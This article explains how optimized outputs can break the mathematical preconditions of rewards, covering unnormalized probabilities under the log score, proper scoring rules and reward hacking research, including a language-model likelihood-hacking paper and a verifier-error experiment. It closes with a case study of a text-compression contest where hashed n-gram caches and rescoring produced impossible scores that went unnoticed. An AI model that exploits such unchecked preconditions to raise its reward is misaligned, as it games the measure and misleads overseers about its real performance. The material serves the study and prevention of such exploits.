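# Rewards Whose Mathematical Preconditions the Optimized Policy Can Violate

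## What a reward takes for granted about the output it scores

In machine learning, a reward is a number that represents how good an output is, and reinforcement learning methods train a system to produce outputs with higher rewards. Researchers call the system being trained a policy, meaning a rule, often partly random, that produces an output for each situation. These terms also apply when nobody trains anything. When teams compete in a forecasting contest, or a program generates thousands of candidate answers and keeps the best, the search for high scores serves as the policy.

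Optimization pressure is the selection of outputs or policies by score, through training, search or competition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats optimization in a similarly broad way, as any search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher reward, whether or not it ever reaches the best policy.

Some rewards come with a mathematical proof that the best-scoring output is the one people want. These proofs rely on assumptions, some of which are about the output itself. Suppose a weather service pays a forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever weather occurred. If her probabilities for a rainy day and a dry day sum to one, she does best on average by reporting what she believes. If nobody checks the sum, she can report 100% for both and be paid every day as if she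 had predicted the weather perfectly. The requirement that the probabilities sum to one is a precondition, meaning a mathematical condition on the output, or on how it was produced, without which the score loses its intended meaning.

### A theorem about one set, a search over a larger one

The theorem behind the reward guarantees that, among valid outputs (those that meet the precondition), the one with the highest expected score is the desired one. The optimizer, however, searches every output the scoring program accepts. If these include invalid outputs, the theorem doesn't cover them, but the formula still scores them, and some may score higher than any valid output.

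The problem arises only when the formula returns an ordinary score for an invalid output. Taking the logarithm of a negative number produces an error in ordinary arithmetic, so a forecaster gains nothing by reporting a negative probability. But the logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47, so the formula scores an impossible probability of 160% as if it were valid.

The gap between V and A hardly arises in statistical theory, because statisticians write V into their definitions. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a forecast of several mutually exclusive events as a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and it defines a scoring rule as proper (truthful reports maximize its expected value) only relative to a stated class of distributions. A program that receives the list from a policy enforces none of these conditions unless someone writes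 code to check them.

### Probability, entropy and the log score

A probability distribution over a finite list of outcomes gives each outcome a non-negative number, and the numbers sum to one. For a continuous quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, any exact value usually has probability zero, so we describe the probabilities with a density. A density is a non-negative function with a total area of one under its curve, and the area over an interval is the probability that the quantity falls in that interval. The total mass Z of any non-negative function q is its sum or integral over all possible outcomes. Statisticians call a function normalized if Z = 1, as it is for distributions and densities.

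When outcome y occurs, the log score of a report q is log q(y), measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) points out that computing the score requires only the value of the reported function at the outcome that occurs. This is convenient, but it is also the weak point, because finding the normalizing constant Z would require the values at all the other outcomes, which the calculation never uses.

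Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. The entropy of the true distribution h is H(h) = −Σ h(y) log h(y), summed over all outcomes. A fair coin has entropy log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a coin that always lands heads has entropy zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(h, p) = Σ h(y) log(h(y)/p(y)), is the average log score that a forecaster loses by reporting a normalized p when the truth is h. It is never negative and is zero only when p and h agree.

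The proof of that last fact depends on normalization. For every positive number t, log t is at most t − 1. Therefore −KL(h, p) = Σ h log(p/h) ≤ Σ h(p/h − 1), which is at most the sum of p minus the sum of h, or 1 − 1 = 0. If p summed to two, the same steps would give a bound of 1 instead of 0, and the loss from a false report could become a gain.

### Where the extra score comes from

Now let the policy report any non-negative function q whose total mass Z is finite and above zero. Dividing by Z gives a normalized report, q/Z, with the same relative judgements about the outcomes. The log score then splits in two:

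log q(y) = log(q(y)/Z) + log Z

Next, average both sides over outcomes from the true distribution h. Z does not depend on y, so log Z stays as it is. The remaining term is the average log score of a normalized report, and adding and subtracting Σ h log h turns it into −H(h) − KL(h, q/Z). The result is

expected log score = −H(h) − KL(h, q/Z) + log Z

The same steps work for densities, with integrals in place of sums, provided the integrals are finite. The entropy term depends only on the data, so the report can't change it unless the forecaster can influence events. The KL term shrinks as the relative probabilities in the report approach the true ones, so this is the term that rewards knowledge. The log Z term depends only on the report's scale.

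Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, state the identity without its last term, log Z, for statistical programs with total mass one. For those programs, raising the score is the same as shrinking the KL divergence from the data. The failure they call likelihood hacking, in which a language model writes programs whose mass is not one, begins when log Z can vary.

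A small case shows the sizes involved. Suppose it rains on 80% of days, which gives an entropy of 0.50 nats.

| Report (rain, dry) | Z | KL(h, q/Z) | log Z | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.19 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 1.0, 1.0 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| 1.6, 0.4 | 2 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

A normalized report can average at most −0.50 nats, which a forecaster earns by reporting the exact odds. Doubling both numbers in the coin-toss report raises its score by log 2 = 0.69 nats, to 0, but adds no information about the weather because the ratio between rain and dry stays the same. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can therefore beat one who reports the exact odds by an average of half a nat a day.

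Because the KL term cannot be negative, a report with total mass Z can exceed the honest ceiling by at most log Z, and it gains the full amount only if its relative probabilities are exactly right. Nothing here limits Z itself. The coin-toss forecaster can gain at most 0.19 nats by learning about the weather, but she gains 0.69 each time she doubles all her reported probabilities, and she can keep doubling them. Strong optimization will very likely find the second route unless something blocks it. It also favors errors that make Z too large over errors that make it too small, since a report with Z below one loses score.

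The ceiling applies to averages, so a high score in a small sample proves little. On a single rainy day, the honest forecaster scores log 0.8 = −0.22, which is above −0.50 by luck. With a finite list of outcomes, a positive log score does prove a violation, because it requires a "probability" above one. This test doesn't work for densities, because a valid density can exceed one. A uniform density on an interval one hundredth wide has height 100 and earns a log score of 4.6, with Z exactly one.

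Scoring a reported density also assumes that the data have a density. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which entrants could use densities on the real line to predict quantities that took only discrete values. The log score rewarded artificially high densities at those values. A forecaster can raise the score without limit by making the spikes narrower and taller while keeping the total area at one. The identity doesn't rule this out, because data confined to a few exact values have no density h.

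With only two outcomes, rain and dry, checking Z takes one addition. For complicated models, it means evaluating an integral that *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) calls "prohibitively expensive even for moderately high dimensions". Some scoring rules avoid this problem because they are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying the report by a constant doesn't change the score. The log score is not homogeneous, as *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* (2021) notes.

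### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

Many rewards go wrong even when the output violates no precondition. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. In their own example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point under the true reward. If the reward used for training counts only the attic, a robot that cleans just the attic outscores one that cleans the other two rooms, although its work is worth half as much. Every choice of rooms is a valid output, but the reward leaves out most of what the owner wants.

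In an experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a language model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, according to a table in the prompt, and give the resulting 12-digit string. Outputs in the wrong format get no reward, as intended, but the verifier checks only the last pair of a well-formed answer. Since each output digit is a 1 or a 2, 1,024 well-formed answers end in the right pair and get full reward, though only one of them is correct.

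The two cases need different fixes. If the weather forecaster can only report probabilities that sum to one, the theorem applies again. The digit experiment already restricts rewards to well-formed answers, but wrong answers can still be rewarded, so fixing it requires changing the reward.

Both failures are reward hacking in the sense of Skalse and colleagues, who call two rewards hackable relative to a set of policies if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. The expected log score and closeness to the truth (a small KL divergence) rank normalized reports the same way, so they are unhackable on that set. If the set includes reports of any mass, the doubled coin-toss report scores higher than the perfect forecast but is further from the truth. The choice of set also matters in the general theory. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which restates two of Skalse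 and colleagues' theorems and corrects the second, explains that under mild conditions no interesting unhackable proxy exists on sufficiently large sets of policies, while finite sets always allow one. Those theorems concern rewards that add up over a policy's individual actions, so they do not apply directly to the log score.

Karwowski and colleagues classify likelihood hacking as "extremal Goodhart". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use this term for cases where selection on a measure pushes a system into a region where the measure's old relation to the goal no longer holds. Their category includes measures that are correct estimators only in certain regions, which fits a broken precondition well. The word "extremal" is less apt, since a report with Z = 1.05 gains 0.05 nats and looks quite ordinary. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that a breakdown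 of the extremal kind may not be observable at all under weak optimization.

### Output, process and world

A precondition can break in the output, in the process that produced the output, or in the world that the output affects.

Total mass is a condition on the output, and so is the requirement that a proof submitted to a checker prove the stated theorem and not an easier one. Some conditions are less obvious. The Hyvärinen score depends only on the slope and curvature of a density's logarithm, which makes Z irrelevant, but *Generalised Score Matching on Convex Domains* (2026) shows that where the possible outcomes have a boundary, the score is proper only for densities that satisfy a condition there. Waiting times, for example, cannot fall below zero. Suppose the true density is exponential, e^(−x), and a forecaster reports λe^(−λx), choosing λ herself. The logarithm of her report has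 slope −λ and no curvature, so her score is λ²/2 whatever the data are, and lower is better. The truth, λ = 1, scores 0.5, while λ = 0.1 scores 0.005 even though it predicts waits ten times too long. Both reports are normalized, but the proof of propriety also requires a boundary term to vanish, and that term does not vanish for exponential densities, which are highest at zero.

An output can pass every check on its contents and still violate a condition on how it was produced. The derivation of the log Z identity holds q fixed while averaging over y, which assumes that the policy chose q without knowing y. A forecaster who sees the answer first can give it probability one. Her report has Z = 1 and gets the highest log score possible for a normalized forecast over a finite list, but it demonstrates no forecasting skill. Karwowski and colleagues include this condition in the protocol of their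 formal model, where the program's author receives training data and submits the program before the examiner draws the held-out data for the score. Rewards based on random samples also depend on how the samples were produced, because a sample average estimates the intended quantity only if the samples come from the stated distribution or the formula corrects for the difference.

The derivation also takes h as given. If the forecaster can influence the event, entropy is no longer constant, and the forecaster can raise the score by reducing it. Someone with power over a fifty-fifty event could make it certain, report 100%, and raise the best attainable score from −0.69 to 0 with a report that is both normalized and true. Manheim and Garrabrant call the general pattern causal Goodhart. In their example, a planner relies on a wind-speed model to build windmills, which then change the wind enough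 to invalidate the model. This can happen even if the planner understood the original relationship and had no uncertainty about it.

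## Probability forecasts that need not add up to one

Meteorologists were the first to need scores for probability forecasts. In 1950 Glenn Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and proposed a quadratic one, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. I. J. Good proposed the log score two years later. Today the forecasting sites Good Judgement Open and Metaculus score their users by Brier's rule and the log score, respectively.

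A scoring rule gives a score S(p, i) to a forecaster who reports the probabilities p = (p₁, …, pₘ) and then sees outcome i. If the true probabilities are h, her expected score is Σ hᵢ S(p, i). Under a proper rule, reporting h maximizes her expected score, and under a strictly proper rule, h is the only report that does. This assumes that nobody can influence the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces this assumption to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

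### Proper scores as tangents

Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some rules with infinite values, every proper rule comes from a convex function G. The graph of a convex function curves upward like a bowl, so a tangent that touches it at one point lies nowhere above it. To score a report p, draw the tangent at p and follow it to the corner where outcome i has probability one. The height of the tangent there is the score:

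S(p, i) = G(p) + G′(p)·(eᵢ − p)

Here G′(p) is the slope of G at p, and eᵢ is the list with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Because the tangent is flat, averaging its heights at the corners with weights h gives its height at h. That height is at most G(h), which is what a forecaster who reports h gets. The rule is strictly proper if G is strictly convex, meaning its graph has no straight stretches.

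With two outcomes, the bowl is a curve and the tangent is a line. One example is G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², where p is the probability of rain. A forecaster who reports 0.8 gets 0.92 if it rains and −0.28 if it doesn't. If rain and dry are equally likely, she averages 0.32, but would average 0.5 by honestly reporting 0.5.

Gneiting and Raftery state the theorem only for reports that are probability distributions. But the tangent argument needs h, not p, to sum to one, and h does because it is the truth. If the bowl extends over all lists of non-negative numbers, and the score of an unnormalized report also comes from a tangent to it, the truth still does at least as well as any other report. Whether this holds for a particular rule therefore depends on how its formula scores reports that don't sum to one.

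### Four scores for three reports

Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table gives the expected scores of the true forecast, the same forecast doubled, and a report of 100% for every outcome. Z is the sum of the entries in the report r.

| Report | Log: log rᵢ | Quadratic: 2rᵢ − Σrⱼ² | Spherical: rᵢ/√(Σrⱼ²) | Log with mass penalty: log rᵢ − Z + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
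| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −1.03 | 0.38 | 0.62 | −1.03 |
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | −0.34 | 0 | 0.62 | −1.34 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.58 | −2 |

The plain log score ranks the reports in the wrong order. It depends only on the entry for the outcome that occurred, so raising one entry never lowers the score when another outcome occurs. Every rule that scores only that entry has the same flaw. If the score is s(i, rᵢ), the expected score is Σ hᵢ s(i, rᵢ), and a forecaster with no constraint on her report can maximize each term separately. The best value of rᵢ is then the same whether the probability hᵢ of outcome i is 1% or 99%. Only the requirement that the entries sum to one makes her lower one entry to raise another, and so reveal what she believes.

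The quadratic rule does not require the forecast probabilities to add up to one. Its expected score is Σhⱼ² − Σ(rⱼ − hⱼ)², so any departure of the forecast r from the true probabilities h lowers the expected score by the squared distance between them, whether or not the departure changes the sum. The function that generates the rule, G(r) = Σrⱼ², is strictly convex over all lists of numbers.

Under the spherical rule, doubling a report doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the score stays the same. The all-ones report, for example, earns the same score as an even three-way forecast. Since scaling a report doesn't change its score, anyone who wants to use the numbers as probabilities must first divide them by their sum. The graph of G(r) = √(Σrⱼ²) is a cone with its tip at zero. It is straight along every line out from the tip, which is why the true probabilities and their positive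 multiples earn the same score.

### Repairing the log score

With the mass penalty, the expected score of a report r is Σ hᵢ log rᵢ − Σ rᵢ + 1. Its derivative with respect to rᵢ is hᵢ/rᵢ − 1, which is zero exactly when rᵢ = hᵢ. Since the function is concave, the truth is its only maximum, with no constraint on the sum. The identity for the log score from the previous section leads to the same result:

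expected penalized score = −H(h) − KL(h, r/Z) + (log Z − Z + 1)

Since log Z is never more than Z − 1, the bracket is zero at Z = 1 and negative everywhere else. Doubling the true forecast raises the log term by log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats but raises the penalty by 1, a net loss of 0.31. If the score subtracted only half of Z, however, the derivative would be hᵢ/rᵢ − ½, and the best report would be double the true forecast.

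The penalty was in the theory from the start. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules*, describe a large family of proper rules, the Bregman scores, and Boeken and colleagues give the same family as rewards. For a convex function φ of one variable, the score is

S(q, y) = φ′(q(y)) + ∫ [φ(q(x)) − q(x)φ′(q(x))] dx

Choosing φ(s) = s² gives the quadratic rule. Both papers say that φ(s) = s log s gives the log score, which is correct for normalized forecasts. Without normalization, it gives the penalized version, log q(y) + 1 − Z, which reduces to the log score when Z = 1. The proof that these rules are proper uses only the convexity of φ at each point, so it covers reports of any finite mass, provided that the integrals are finite.

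Barthelmé and Chopin (2014), in *The Poisson transform for unnormalised statistical models*, derive the same penalty from Poisson point processes, which scatter a random number of points over a space. An intensity function λ gives the density of points, and its integral is the expected number of points. The log-likelihood of an observed set of points is the sum of log λ over the points, minus that integral. The paper treats n observations as points of a process with intensity n·r, where r is an unnormalized model of the data with integral Z. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood is then the sum of [log r(yᵢ) − Z] over the observations. For a report with Z = 2, the expected number of points is twice the number observed, and this mismatch lowers the likelihood.

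Barthelmé and Chopin write r(y) = exp(f(y) + ν), where f gives the shape of the model and the free number ν sets its scale. For a fixed shape, the best ν is −log ∫ exp(f), which makes the total mass one. Substituting it back leaves the ordinary log-likelihood minus the constant n. The method therefore chooses the same parameters as maximum likelihood, and Barthelmé and Chopin show that it also gives the same confidence intervals. If the forecast depends on circumstances, as when each day's weather depends on the day before, each circumstance has its own total mass. Ignoring these totals leads in general to estimates that do not converge.

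The penalty brings back the integral Z, which takes a lot of computation to evaluate. But Z is now outside the logarithm, so random sampling can give unbiased estimates of the gradient, which it generally cannot do for the ordinary likelihood. Noise-contrastive estimation, a method for training energy-based models, approximates the same objective.

### Why incoherent forecasts can still win

An older theory suggests that nobody gains by breaking the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti began it with the quadratic score, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended it to all continuous, strictly proper scores for single events. A list of probabilities is coherent if some probability distribution agrees with every number on it. The paper proves that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a strictly lower penalty in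 every possible case. It also proves that no other forecast does at least as well as a given coherent forecast in every case.

In one example, event E cannot happen without event F, but a forecaster gives E a probability of 0.95 and F only 0.55. Under the quadratic penalty, a second forecaster who gives E 0.6 and F 0.9 receives a lower penalty in all three possible outcomes: 0.17 against 0.205 if both events happen, 0.37 against 1.105 if only F happens, and 1.17 against 1.205 if neither does.

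The proof is geometric. Each possible state of the world can be written as a list of ones and zeros, one entry per event, and the coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the list for the state that occurs. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one brings it closer to every list. For example, the doubled forecast (1.0, 0.6, 0.4) moves to about (0.67, 0.27, 0.07), which lowers its penalty by the same amount, 1/3, whichever outcome occurs. For other scores, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a measure of separation built from the score's convex function.

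None of this protects the plain log score, because Predd and colleagues add up a score for every event, including those that did not happen. In the log version of their setup, the penalty for giving an event probability x is −log x if it happens and −log(1 − x) if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives both rain and dry a probability of 0.9. Only one can happen, so her total penalty is 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41 nats, against 1.39 for a forecaster who gives each 0.5. The plain log score counts only the event that happened, so her penalty falls to 0.11, which beats the even forecaster's 0.69. Predd and colleagues also limit every forecast to the range from zero to one, so their theorem does not cover a probability of 160%.

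They left open what happens with discontinuous scores. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2021) proves that a condition weaker than continuity is enough for the result and that this condition is the best possible. Pruss calls a score strictly proper only if an honest forecast beats every other forecast, including incoherent ones, in expectation. The plain log score fails that definition because the incoherent forecast (1, 1, 1) beats the honest one.

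### Scores that ignore the scale

The obvious remedy is to divide each report by its sum, Z, before scoring it. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, note that this extends any scoring rule to unnormalized reports. The log score becomes log rᵢ − log Z, where rᵢ is the entry for the outcome that occurred, and computing Z requires every entry of the report. The paper also shows that if a proper rule uses only the realized entry, its score must depend on the report's scale unless the rule is trivial.

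A rule can avoid the full sum if it also uses a few neighboring entries, because ratios between entries don't depend on the scale. Dawid and colleagues apply this idea to estimating the number of fish in a lake by repeatedly catching one at random, tagging it and throwing it back. Fish that are never caught leave no record, so the model must condition on at least one catch, and the resulting normalizing constant leaves maximum likelihood without an explicit solution. A scale-free score gives a simple formula. It estimates the average number of catches per fish in the lake by subtracting the number of fish caught exactly once from the total number of catches, then dividing by the number of different fish caught. If 100 catches produce 60 different fish, 35 of them caught only once, the estimate is 65/60, or 1.08 catches per fish, which implies about 92 fish in the lake.

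For densities, the slope u of log q takes the place of ratios, since it doesn't depend on the scale either. One could measure a report's error by the average squared difference between u and v, the slope of log h, but nobody knows v. Aapo Hyvärinen found a way to remove it. Half the expected squared difference is

½∫hu² − ∫huv + ½∫hv²

The last term doesn't depend on the report. In the middle term, hv equals h′, the derivative of h. Integration by parts then turns −∫h′u into ∫hu′, provided that hu vanishes at both ends of the range, which it did not for the exponential waiting times. The remaining expression is the expected value of Hyvärinen's score, u′(y) + ½u(y)², where lower is better. If the truth is a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the forecaster knows its mean, she averages −0.50 by reporting the correct standard deviation, −0.22 by reporting 2, and 4 by reporting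 0.5.

Parry and colleagues looked for proper scores that depend on a density and its first m derivatives at the outcome. They found new ones for every even m but none for odd m. All the new scores can be computed without the normalizing constant. *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) applies such scores to models with infinite total mass, which can't be normalized and so have no normalized log score.

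Ignoring scale can also hide real errors. *Local proper scoring rules of order two* (2011) points out that Hyvärinen's score may not be strictly proper if the densities being compared are all zero at the same point. Suppose a courier delivers in the morning or the afternoon, and the density of delivery times falls to zero at noon. A forecaster can multiply the morning half by one constant and the afternoon half by another without changing the slope of the log density on either side of noon. Two normalized reports, one giving the morning 90% and the other 50%, then get the same score, although at most one is right.

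### Normalized densities on rounded data

Narrow spikes, which the log score rewarded in the 2005 forecasting challenge, can raise the score on any rounded data, and computers store measurements as rounded numbers. Suppose a thermometer records whole degrees from 0 to 19, all equally likely. A flat density over the 20-degree range has height 1/20 and scores log(1/20) = −3.00 nats. If the forecaster instead puts 1/20 of the mass in a spike of width s at each whole degree, each spike has height 1/(20s), and she scores −3.00 − log s. The score is −0.69 for spikes a tenth of a degree wide, 1.61 for a hundredth, and 10.82 for a millionth. The spikes correctly reflect that the thermometer records only whole degrees, but narrowing them further raises the score without limit and adds no information about the temperature.

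Using another density score doesn't help. The quadratic score of these spikes is 1/(20s), which rises from 0.05 for the flat density to 5 for spikes a hundredth of a degree wide. Hyvärinen's score is also unbounded, because at the top of a narrow normal curve it equals minus one over the variance.

The gains add up across measurements. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, so making every spike ten times narrower adds about 7,000 nats. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) reports that real differences between models on images of this size can be in the thousands of nats. It adds that scores are inflated even on held-out test data, because new images use the same 256 brightness levels as the old ones.

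The usual remedy, called dequantization, is to add noise u, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each recorded value x before scoring. Let Q(x) be the mass that the density q puts between x and x + 1. Because the logarithm is concave, the average of log q(x + u) over u is at most the log of the average, which is log Q(x). Since the values of Q sum to at most one, the expected score cannot exceed −H, where H is the entropy of the rounded data. *Flow++* (2019) concludes that training with this noise cannot make a density collapse onto the recorded values.

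In the thermometer example, the ceiling is −3.00 nats, which the flat density reaches. A more careful cheat puts half of her probability mass in spikes a hundredth of a degree wide and spreads the other half evenly. Without noise, she scores 0.93 nats. With noise, 99% of the scored values miss the spikes, and her average falls to −3.64 nats, below the honest forecaster's.

The guarantee applies to the average over the noise, but training uses only samples of that noise. *AdaCat* (2022) reports that using one noise sample at a time did not stop its model's density from collapsing into narrow bins, even on unrounded data. A finite training set is a list of exact values, so spikes can raise the training score there too. To fix this, *AdaCat* calculates the average over the noise exactly. The type of noise also matters. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025)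 describes a mismatch in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They are trained on data with bell-shaped noise around each recorded value, but the usual evaluation adds uniform noise.

Gneiting and Raftery recommend scoring cumulative probabilities instead of densities. The continuous ranked probability score compares F(t), the reported probability that the quantity is at most t, with a step function that is 0 for t below the outcome and 1 from the outcome on. It integrates the squared difference over all t, and lower scores are better. Narrowing a spike only makes F rise more abruptly. In the thermometer example, the flat density scores 3.34 degrees on average, and infinitely narrow spikes improve that only to 3.33. The rule also penalizes excess mass, because the score is infinite if F levels off above one.

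The other remedy they mention is to restrict forecasts to the values that can occur. The forecaster then reports a probability for each whole degree, and her score is log Q(x), which involves no density. Theis and colleagues note that the negative of this score, with logarithms to base 2, is the average number of bits that an ideal compression program based on Q needs to store a value. Narrower spikes leave Q unchanged, so they cannot reduce that number.

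## Invalid probabilities in a text-compression contest

From March 18 to April 30, 2026, OpenAI ran a public contest called Parameter Golf. Entrants trained a language model, a program that predicts text, in at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 processors. The model's weights (its learned numbers) and its code together could take up at most 16 megabytes. The goal was to predict a fixed sample of web text, held back from training, as well as possible.

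OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants. Most participants mentioned using coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs. They submitted entries as pull requests, public proposals to change a shared code repository, so anyone could read a leading entry and build on it.

### Bits per byte

A language model reads text as tokens, chunks of a few characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The contest charged the model −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 costs ten. The score is the total cost divided by the length of the text in bytes:

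bits per byte = −Σ log₂ pₜ / number of bytes

This measure is the log score with its sign reversed, in bits instead of nats, so lower is better. In *Parameter Golf*, a study of the contest's public record, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) explain that counting bytes lets judges compare models with different vocabularies. A model that gives all 256 possible bytes the same probability scores 8. OpenAI's starting model scored 1.2244, and the best verified score in the study's contest period was 1.058. OpenAI later accepted an entry that scored 1.057.

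The test text is about 151 million bytes long, so at 1.058 bits per byte it would compress to about 20 megabytes. In late March, contestants began to claim much stronger compression. OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), the repository's list of submissions, includes one entry at 0.0881 bits per byte and another at 0.00000035. At the second rate, the whole text would fit into 53 bits, or less than seven bytes.

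### A cache that expects every token

Most of these entries added an n-gram cache to the language model. An n-gram cache counts which tokens have followed which short sequences. If "once upon a" has occurred ten times and "time" came next in nine of them, the cache gives "time" a probability of 0.9. The cache takes up none of the 16 megabytes because the program builds it during the test from text it has already scored.

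A cache that looks at the last four tokens has about a trillion possible contexts, even with a vocabulary of only 1,024 tokens. To save memory, the contest entries used hashing, in which a fixed formula assigns each context to one of a few million counters, called buckets. When two contexts land in the same bucket, called a collision, they share a counter. A second table counts each pair of a context and the token that followed it. The cache's probability for a token is the pair count divided by the context count.

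Collisions push counts up and never down, and a short calculation gives their effect on the total mass. Let n be the number of times a context has really occurred, V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and L the load, meaning the average number of counts that other sequences have left in each bucket. The context's counter then reads n + L. The pair counters for the V tokens contain n real counts between them, plus L false ones each, so they add up to n + VL. Dividing gives

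Z = (n + VL)/(n + L)

For example, V could be 1,024 and L could be 59. The test text has about 63 million tokens at this vocabulary size, so a table with a million buckets reaches roughly that load by the end of the text.

| Times the context has occurred (n) | Z | "Probability" of a token that never followed it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1,007 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 381 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 0.006 |
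| 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 0.00006 |

Suppose "once upon a" has occurred once, followed by "time". The context counter and the counter for "time" both read 60, and the counter for every other token reads about 59. The cache therefore gives "time" a probability of 1 and any other token, such as "banana", about 0.98, so it appears to predict whatever comes next almost perfectly.

Nobody saw this in the scores because the log score uses only the probability of the token that occurred. The programs looked up only that token's probability and never computed the other 1,023 values, which would have shown that the cache assigned an equally high probability to every token. By the log Z identity, a total mass of 1,007 can reduce the measured loss by up to ten bits per token, which is the entire loss from guessing at random among 1,024 tokens.

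The early entries made the problem even harder to notice by giving the cache a small weight. *Podracing* (newjordan, 2026) mixed 80% of the language model's probability with 20% of a cache's and improved from 1.120 to 1.046 bits per byte, a gain that seemed plausible. But when a cache gives every token a probability near 1, a 20% share keeps each token's mixed probability at or above about 0.2. The loss on any token is then at most about 2.3 bits, however badly the language model predicted it.

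The formula also explains why smaller hash tables with more collisions could improve the score, as abaybektursun reported in *RFC*, a proposal for deciding whether to allow caches. *RFC* attributed the improvement to collisions helping counts reach the minimum at which the cache started making predictions. Collisions destroy information about the text, so they should make a predictor with valid probabilities worse, but they also raise L, and with it Z. For a context that has occurred 100 times, cutting the table to a quarter of its size raises the load from 59 to 236 and Z from 381 to about 720.

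### What remained after normalization

Dividing by Z removes nearly all of the cache's apparent predictive accuracy on rare contexts. After one occurrence of "once upon a", the normalized probability of "time" is 60/60,417, or about one in 1,007, and that of "banana" is one in 1,024. Uniform guessing among 1,024 tokens uses ten bits per token, or a little over 4 bits per byte, and the normalized cache would do hardly better on such contexts.

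Contexts that have occurred thousands of times keep more of their information, so only a test can show how much a normalized cache helps on real text. One participant ran such a test on another participant's entry.

The creator of that entry had tried to fix the problem. Idan3011 (2026), in *[Closed] Phrase Cache + N-gram Backoff + EMA-GPU (val_bpb=0.2722)*, had reached 0.2722 with the usual single lookup. The next version looked up the counts of all 1,024 tokens and scored 0.3922. Idan3011 presented this version as properly normalized and attributed the 0.12 increase to collisions that had made the earlier score artificially low.

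The new version gathered the 1,024 pair counts, picked out the one for the token that occurred, and still divided it by the context count. The correct denominator is the sum of the 1,024 pair counts. (Both versions also added a small contribution from the language model, which doesn't affect the argument.) AnirudhRahul (2026), in *Rerun of #972 with actual full-vocab normalization*, corrected the denominator, ran the program again and got 1.5134 bits per byte. The language model alone scored 1.1474 in the same run, so the cache had made the predictions worse.

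The entry gave the cache and the language model equal weight, so a token's mixed probability was never less than half of the language model's. Halving a token's probability adds one bit to its code length, so the cache could add at most about 0.41 bits per byte, and it actually added 0.37. Idan3011 had found the same error independently, agreed that the whole gain came from collisions, and withdrew the entry that day.

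Reading the code doesn't reliably catch this kind of error. In April an automated reviewer that searched submissions for known patterns classified the corrected rerun as a pure language model with no cache and recommended accepting it, although the cache was still in the file.

### The ruling and the copies

An organizer had nearly identified the problem on March 25, in a comment on newjordan's entry. The organizer called the cache idea "directionally legal" but worried that the program computed a probability only for the correct token, which would not be available when generating text. The organizer then dismissed the worry, assuming that the shortcut only saved computing time and that a calculation over the whole vocabulary would give a similar score, which would be true of a normalized cache.

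Two days later, the organizers retroactively banned n-gram caches, according to *Return to the Competition*, a diary by the participant anthonymaio. The ban threatened an entry by anthonymaio that had scored 0.9642. A diary article celebrating that entry appeared the same day.

The contest started without a rule on normalization. *Parameter Golf*, a history of the contest by the participant leon2k2k2k, lists four conditions that came out of a public discussion while the contest was running. A token's probability may depend only on earlier tokens. The probabilities must sum to exactly one. A program that learns during the test must score each piece of text before learning from it. It may score each token only once. The second condition is a precondition on the output, and the other three are preconditions on how the program produced it.

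The last condition rules out another source of extreme scores. Some programs went through the text once to fill the cache, then scored it again with the answers already in the cache. *Record attempt* (aamodbhatt, 2026) reported 0.118 bits per byte with two passes, and the organizers ruled that this method leaked test tokens into the predictions. The entry at 0.00000035 also rescored the full text, so collisions alone don't account for its seven bytes.

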